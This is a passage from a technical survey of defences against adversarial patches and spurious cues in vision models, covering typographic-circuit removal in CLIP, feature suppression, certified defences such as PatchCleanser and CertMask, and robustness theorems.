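On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the correction raised the mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6%. On the other networks, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1%. At an AUC of 0.763, a picture of the cue alone still scores higher than a real example in about 24% of pairs. The correction covers only the 322 cues that people had identified, so a patch optimised against the corrected network could still raise the logit through any direction that nobody had marked. Spurious ImageNet consists of fixed,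 natural photographs, so the improvement doesn't show how the network would respond to such a patch.

### Removing the attention heads that carry text

Written words are a more specific target because CLIP seems to process them in a few identifiable places. Each layer of a vision transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that pass information about text to the class token.

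They began by training linear probes to read either the object or the overlaid word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the probes identified the word with more than 99% accuracy. To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

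$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to tile $t$ of picture $x$. The fraction is the share of this attention that falls on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

Dyslexify goes through the heads in order of score, starting with the highest. It sets a head's contribution to the class token to zero if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by 1%, or after ten heads in a row whose removal doesn't help. It removed at most 10.1% of the heads in any of the five CLIP models. In a separate experiment, Hufe and colleagues made the class token attend more to itself and less to the picture in these heads. This reduced the effect of the misleading words, which supports the claim that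 these heads cause the problem.

Accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) with misleading words added to the images rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on the clean version fell by less than 1%. On other clean datasets, the largest drops were 1.74% on pictures of aircraft and 1.17% on pictures of food, both in the same model. The edited models are also worse at using text, an intended effect that these figures don't include. Hufe and colleagues recommend them only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

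The attacks in these tests used words that were not tailored to the defence. An adaptive attacker could search for fonts, sizes or positions that still work through the remaining heads, and an optimised patch without words may not depend on the removed heads. The edit also barely changes the outputs for individual tiles, so it would probably do little to protect a model like LLaVA, which receives those outputs instead of the class token.

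### Suppressing individual features

An attention head may carry information besides text, so removing features found by a sparse autoencoder could be more precise than removing the whole head. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares ImageNet-100 pictures with and without added words to find the features in CLIP's last layer that represent text. It expands this set with features that have similar directions, then suppresses all of them. The table gives accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading text. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra token to add to CLIP's captions.

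| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Feature suppression | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, these collections contain 1,000, 110 and 171 pictures. The gain on PAINT is therefore about four pictures, and the difference between the two methods there is about one. The gains on the other two collections are more convincing. All the figures are for attacked pictures, so they don't show how suppression affects clean ones. The collections also existed before the defence, so their attacks aren't adaptive. *Label-Free Localization* applies a related method, which trains its sparse network on ordinary ImageNet pictures without labels.

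Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, also tested feature suppression against optimised patches, but in robot-control models rather than classifiers. The models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers switched a patch on and off while the robot worked in simulation, and chose the sparse-autoencoder feature whose activation best tracked the patch's presence. They then weakened that feature only at moments when a linear probe detected a patch.

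The timing of the suppression was essential. When no patch was present, π0.5 completed 54.4% of its tasks without the defence and 54.6% with it, but only 35.2% when the defence suppressed the feature all the time. SmolVLA's completion rate fell from 41.4% to 36.6% with the normal defence.

The benefit was small. The largest of the four gains against optimised patches was for π0.5, whose success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared for ten short intervals in each attempt. The other gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, which could easily be chance in 500 attempts. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence slightly lowered π0.5's success rate, from 12.4% to 9.0%.

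An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper lowered π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, further than the optimised patch did. With a probe trained on that picture, the defence raised the rate to 33.6%, so it can help considerably against a patch used to train its probe. Horiba and colleagues optimised their patches against the robot's controller, not the defence, and they leave unseen attacks to future work. The probe trained on the optimised patch also flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 2% to 6% of frames with a plain black or white one. It may therefore be detecting a noisy texture, which an attacker could avoid with a smoother or more natural-looking patch.

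## Certified defences and what no defence has removed

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, or against a known one run for more steps. An attacker who fails to get past Horiba and colleagues' probe with a smoother patch can try another kind, and one of Rao and colleagues' networks did much worse when the attacker took more steps. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack in a stated set.

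The proof applies to one picture at a time. Let $x$ be a clean test picture with correct label $y$, let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of all pictures that the attacker could make from it, and let $D$ be the defended classifier. The picture counts as certified if

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

In most work on patches, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every picture that can be made from $x$ by changing only the pixels inside one square of a fixed size, placed anywhere. There are too many to test individually, since a 32-by-32 square has 3,072 colour values. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds. If it is 62%, an attacker limited to pictures in $\mathcal{A}(x)$ cannot push accuracy on the test pictures below 62%, even if they know the defence and all the weights.

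### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is the best-known certified defence against patches. It works with any image classifier and covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but if a mask hides all of it, only unaltered pixels remain and the classifier will probably get the picture right.

PatchCleanser therefore uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one must hide the patch completely. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks in each direction, the spacing $s$ and mask width $m$ are

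$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. The first covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second 33 to 96. A patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier ends by pixel 63, so it lies inside the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 lies inside the second. Using the same spacing vertically gives 36 masks. At least one mask must cover the whole patch, because the proof makes no assumption about what an uncovered strip could do to the classifier.

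The defence first classifies the 36 masked copies of the picture. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the copy's label never changes, the defence returns that label. If the label does change, the defence moves on to the next copy. If the label changes for every copy it tests this way, the defence returns the most common label from the first round.

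Suppose a picture of a banana contains a toaster sticker. In the first round, 34 masked copies get the label "toaster", one whose mask hides the sticker gets "banana", and one whose mask hides half of it gets "kettle". The "kettle" copy fails the second round because a second mask over the sticker changes its label to "banana". The "banana" copy passes because its sticker is already hidden and further masking doesn't change the label.

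To certify a clean picture, a program checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, plus 36 single masks (each mask paired with itself), so the program runs 666 checks. If the picture passes them all, no patch can make the defence return a wrong label:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one.
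- A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority. The copy whose mask hides the patch would have the correct label, and it would already have passed the second round.

A finite number of checks can cover every possible patch because the patch's contents don't matter once a mask hides it. The attacked picture is then identical to the clean picture under the same masks.

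Checking only single masks would not be enough. Suppose hiding the left corner of a picture gives "banana" and hiding the right corner gives "kettle". The attacker could have produced this picture by adding a sticker to the left of a banana picture or to the right of a kettle picture, so no rule can be right in both cases. Hiding both corners leaves the same picture in either case, and the classifier gives it only one label, so at most one of the two clean pictures can pass the check on pairs.

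### Limiting how far a patch reaches

An older approach restricts the network instead of the picture. A feature's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. In networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNets, a patch can change only the features near it. If the fields are $r$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide reaches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

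features in each direction. With 17-pixel fields that start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most 6 in each direction, or 36 in all. The classifier then combines the features by clipping, masking or a majority vote. If the untouched features support the correct class strongly enough, the 36 altered ones can't change the result.

This approach can be fast, because one pass through the network produces all the features. But the small receptive fields exclude larger structures that help the network classify clean pictures. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its early layers have small receptive fields and run once. It then applies double masking to their features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers run many times. Moving the dividing point between early and late layers trades accuracy for speed.

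The table shows results on ImageNet for one square patch covering 2% of the picture, with speed measured on clean pictures using a single workstation graphics card. De-randomised smoothing takes a majority vote among predictions from many small regions, and ECViT does this with a vision transformer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
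| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

PatchCleanser's original figures were slightly higher, at 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified, because its network had trained on additional pictures. The same network scored 84.8% without the defence, so double masking lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. However, its most robust settings are about 90 times slower than an undefended transformer.

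### Better training and newer certificates

A picture fails certification if the classifier makes a mistake under even one pair of masks, so training the classifier to tolerate masks can raise certified accuracy. PatchCleanser trains on pictures with random squares hidden. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead search for the masks that most increase the loss and train on those. For a patch covering 3% of the picture, this raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%.

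Without such training, a defence can end up certifying very few pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that double masking certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with two ordinarily trained networks. When the networks were trained with masks, those figures rose to 53.5% and 60.0%.

The highest recent claim for ImageNet is in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, using a single round of masking. The masks hide every possible patch position six times. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

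CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this voting rule withstands an attacker. Suppose the classifier outputs "banana" under the six masks that hide a toaster sticker, and also under a seventh that leaves only a thin strip of it visible. If it outputs "toaster" under all the others, no label appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "toaster". Without a proof for the voting rule, the 75.5% isn't an established lower bound.

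The method's speed is also uncertain. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use masks 48 pixels wide, and their formula then requires $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ masks. PatchCleanser needs only 36 predictions when the first-round predictions agree. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, Saha and colleagues' training method reached 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy at the same patch size, and PatchCleanser's proof does apply to that method.

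*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness. Certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, but users of a deployed system don't know whether a picture already contains a patch. Suppose a patch makes the underlying classifier label a banana "toaster". Double masking may still return "banana", but the attacked picture can't pass the check, because the mask that hides the patch changes the classifier's label. The user therefore has no guarantee that "banana" is correct.

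MRCert uses up to four masks at once so it can also certify pictures that already contain one patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, it correctly certified 35.1% of those in which a 16-pixel patch had changed the classifier's label, while PatchCURE certified none. The extra guarantee lowers certified accuracy on clean pictures, which for a 32-pixel patch was 39.5% with MRCert and 53.4% with PatchCURE in the same tests. Only 15.6% of the pictures were sure to keep a certificate after an attacker added a patch. Certifying all 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

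Some defences certify only detection, meaning that an attacker can't change the label without setting off an alarm. This is easier, and the best detection methods in the PatchCURE comparison certified about 74% of ImageNet pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a method that certifies almost every picture it classifies correctly. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, which may be enough to disable a system if nobody is available to take over.

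### What the certificates leave open

A certificate covers only the attacks in its stated set, so it doesn't apply if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. When Xiang and colleagues adjusted PatchCleanser's masks for larger patches, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for a 64-pixel square and 20.5% for a 112-pixel square, which covers a quarter of the image.

Certified accuracy also depends on the number and shape of the patches. In a test on 500 pictures, it was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. For a single patch covering 1%, it was 68.2% when the patch had to be square and 49.8% when it could be any rectangle. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE certifies no pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025)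 considers a weaker guarantee, that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses.

These certificates mostly do not cover natural spurious cues. They apply to a small square added to a clean picture, whereas eucalyptus leaves can fill a photograph. A classifier that wrongly labels such a photograph "koala" may give the same label under all 666 combinations of masks, because plenty of leaves remain visible under each one.

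Even when double masking returns the right label, it doesn't remove the response inside the network. In the banana example, the sticker still caused the classifier to label 34 of the 36 copies "toaster", and the defence took the correct label from a copy in which a mask covered the sticker. The toaster features may respond to the sticker as strongly as before, so it can still be a non-target trigger. Clipping, which some defences with small receptive fields use, does weaken the response, but it limits every strong feature without identifying which ones the patch caused.

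### The record of adaptive attacks

The claim that no defence can remove non-target triggering could be based on the record of broken defences, a mathematical theorem, or what the labels mean, and each basis supports a different conclusion.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Each attack was designed for a specific defence, and all thirteen succeeded. Most of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, so a defender's own failure to break a defence is weak evidence that it works. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences partly to illustrate different lessons, so the result doesn't mean that every uncertified defence would fail. The study covered small perturbations, not patches.

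Patch defences have a similar record. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues that exposed weaknesses in earlier uncertified patch defences. One of these, local gradient smoothing, also failed Yu and colleagues' adaptive test. This record justifies treating the reported accuracy of an uncertified defence as an upper bound that a better attack may lower. It doesn't show that all future defences will fail. A valid certificate holds against every attack within its stated set.

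### Theorems and their assumptions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value. They assume that each class follows a probability density with a finite upper bound, so its examples can't all lie in an arbitrarily small part of the cube. If the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of a high-dimensional cube, almost every point in the cube lies outside that labelled region or close to its edge. A random example of the class is therefore very likely to be misclassified or to have a misclassified point nearby, as long as the bound on the density isn't too large.

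Real photographs may not meet that last condition. They fill a tiny part of the cube, since almost every random set of pixel values looks like noise. The bound may therefore be too large to guarantee anything. The theorem also doesn't cover patches. One version lets the attacker change a limited number of pixels completely, but those pixels can be anywhere in the image, while a patch is confined to one region. PatchCleanser's certificates show that the theorem can't be extended to small patches in general, because no square patch covering 2% of the image can succeed against PatchCleanser on 62.1% of the ImageNet test pictures. Those pictures may still be vulnerable to changes scattered across the image.

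In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove a trade-off for an artificial problem with two classes, $y = \pm 1$. One input matches the label with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5. Each of the other $d$ inputs follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is almost useless alone but together they predict the label very well. The attacker may shift every input by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to make all the weak inputs point to the wrong class. For any classifier with accuracy $1 - \delta$ on clean data,

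$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input would be 95% accurate in both cases.

The proof depends on an attacker who changes all the weak inputs at once. A patch attacker can't change most of them but could overwrite the strong one, which the attacker in the theorem can't do. Defending against patches might still involve a trade-off with accuracy, but that would need a separate proof. In practice, double masking and Rao and colleagues' training on optimised patches have both reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

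A simpler argument does show a limit on certified accuracy against patches, but only for pictures whose correct label depends on a small region. For example, two photographs might show the same leaf, one with a ladybird and the other with a bee, where each insect fits inside the same 32-pixel square. An attacker who controls the square can turn either photograph into the other. Certifying the first requires the answer "ladybird" for both photographs, and certifying the second requires "bee" for both, so no classifier can be certified on both. Saha and colleagues found this kind of problem in practice, where some pairs of masks hid the object completely.

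### When the patch shows the target

If the attacker fills the patch with a photograph of a real toaster, the label "toaster" is correct for a system that reports what a picture depicts. A defence that prevented this label for every possible patch would also stop the network from recognising small toasters.

If PatchCleanser certifies a picture of a banana, it returns "banana" whatever appears in the square, whether an optimised sticker or an ordinary toaster. That suits ImageNet, which gives each picture one label, but ignoring the toaster would be a mistake in a system that has to list every object in the scene.

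Removing non-target triggering therefore means removing only the responses to things that are not the target, so what a defence has to remove depends on what the label means.

### Optimised images and monkey neurons

Animals recognise objects without any obvious weakness of this kind, which is one reason to hope for a more complete solution. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) tested neurons in monkeys' visual systems with small image changes optimised to alter their activity, and found them about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks.

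In one example described in a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, the researchers made limited changes to a picture of a dog so that neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (a region involved in recognising objects) would respond as they would to a pressure gauge. According to a commenter, the altered pictures produced a stronger response than any real picture of a gauge, although people still see a dog.

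The comparison suggests that individual neurons in a visual system that works well can respond strongly to optimised images that don't contain their usual target, so copying the responses of such neurons may not make a network robust. It doesn't show that the monkey mistook the dog for a gauge, since the monkey's behaviour depends on many other neurons and on later processing. Another commenter expects that a monkey given more than 100 milliseconds would get the picture right. The similarity between monkeys and trained networks also doesn't prove that every possible visual system has this sensitivity.

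The changes were also small and spread across the picture, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial patches. A closer comparison would be to optimise a visible patch for the same neurons, then record both the neurons' responses and what the monkey reports seeing.
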